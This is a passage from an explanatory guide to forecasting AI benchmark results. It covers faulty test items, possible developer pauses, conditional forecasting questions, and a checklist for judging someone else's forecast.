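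Faulty problems are harder to notice, because the first sign is often that scores stall below 100%. If a share f of the problems have tests that reject correct answers, the forecaster can multiply the predicted score by 1 − f. With f at 16%, roughly what OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, a predicted 95% becomes 80%. This correction fails if models have seen the answers these tests accept in training, as some had. The forecasting question should say whether a corrected version of the benchmark replaces the original. Otherwise the organiser may have to annul the question, as Metaculus did with one about the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

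### Pauses and cancellations

A pause shows up in the data only as an unusually long gap between releases, which can also mean that a developer is training something large. Forecasters can't dismiss the possibility of a pause. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across all frontier developers in 2026, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

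Suppose there is a 20% chance that every frontier developer pauses for three months before the closing date. At 14.5 points a year, a pause would lower the forecast by 3.6 points. Including this possibility lowers the mean forecast by 0.7 and raises the SD from 2.5 to 2.9. The forecaster should add the pause as another case in the mixture rather than use those two summary figures. If only one developer pauses, this may hardly affect the record, because a rival can still set it, but a forecast for that developer's next model could be wrong by months.

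A pause or cancellation can spoil a question about a model's quality, so the organiser can make the question conditional, as in "If the developer releases the model by 31 December, what will it score?" Astral Codex Ten explains that prediction markets have rarely tried such questions, partly because they have to refund the bets if the condition fails. AI forecasters don't have this problem, but in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

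A conditional forecast doesn't estimate the causal effect of its condition. For example, developers are more likely to release a model that passed its safety tests and scored well, so a forecast of 170 given a release doesn't mean that a shelved model would have scored 170 if the developer had released it.

### Judging someone else's forecast

- Could two careful people read the question and settle on different answers? Look for the measure, the test set-up, the edition of the index, the closing date and a rule for cancellations.
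- Is there a full distribution or only a best guess? A single number can't receive a log score, and it hides how much weight the forecaster put on a slowdown or a speed-up.
- Were the data and the method available on the date of the forecast? A backtest that uses later scores, or categories invented later, will look too good.
- How many independent sources of evidence are there? A trend line, an expert who extended it and a language model that read about both may amount to little more than one.
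- Which runs are missing from the data, and why did their developers withhold them?
- How has the forecaster scored over many questions, compared with a simple trend on the same questions? One success is weak evidence, and so is one failure.
- Does the measure represent what you care about? Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A forecast can be right about a benchmark and still mislead someone who wants to know about work of that kind.
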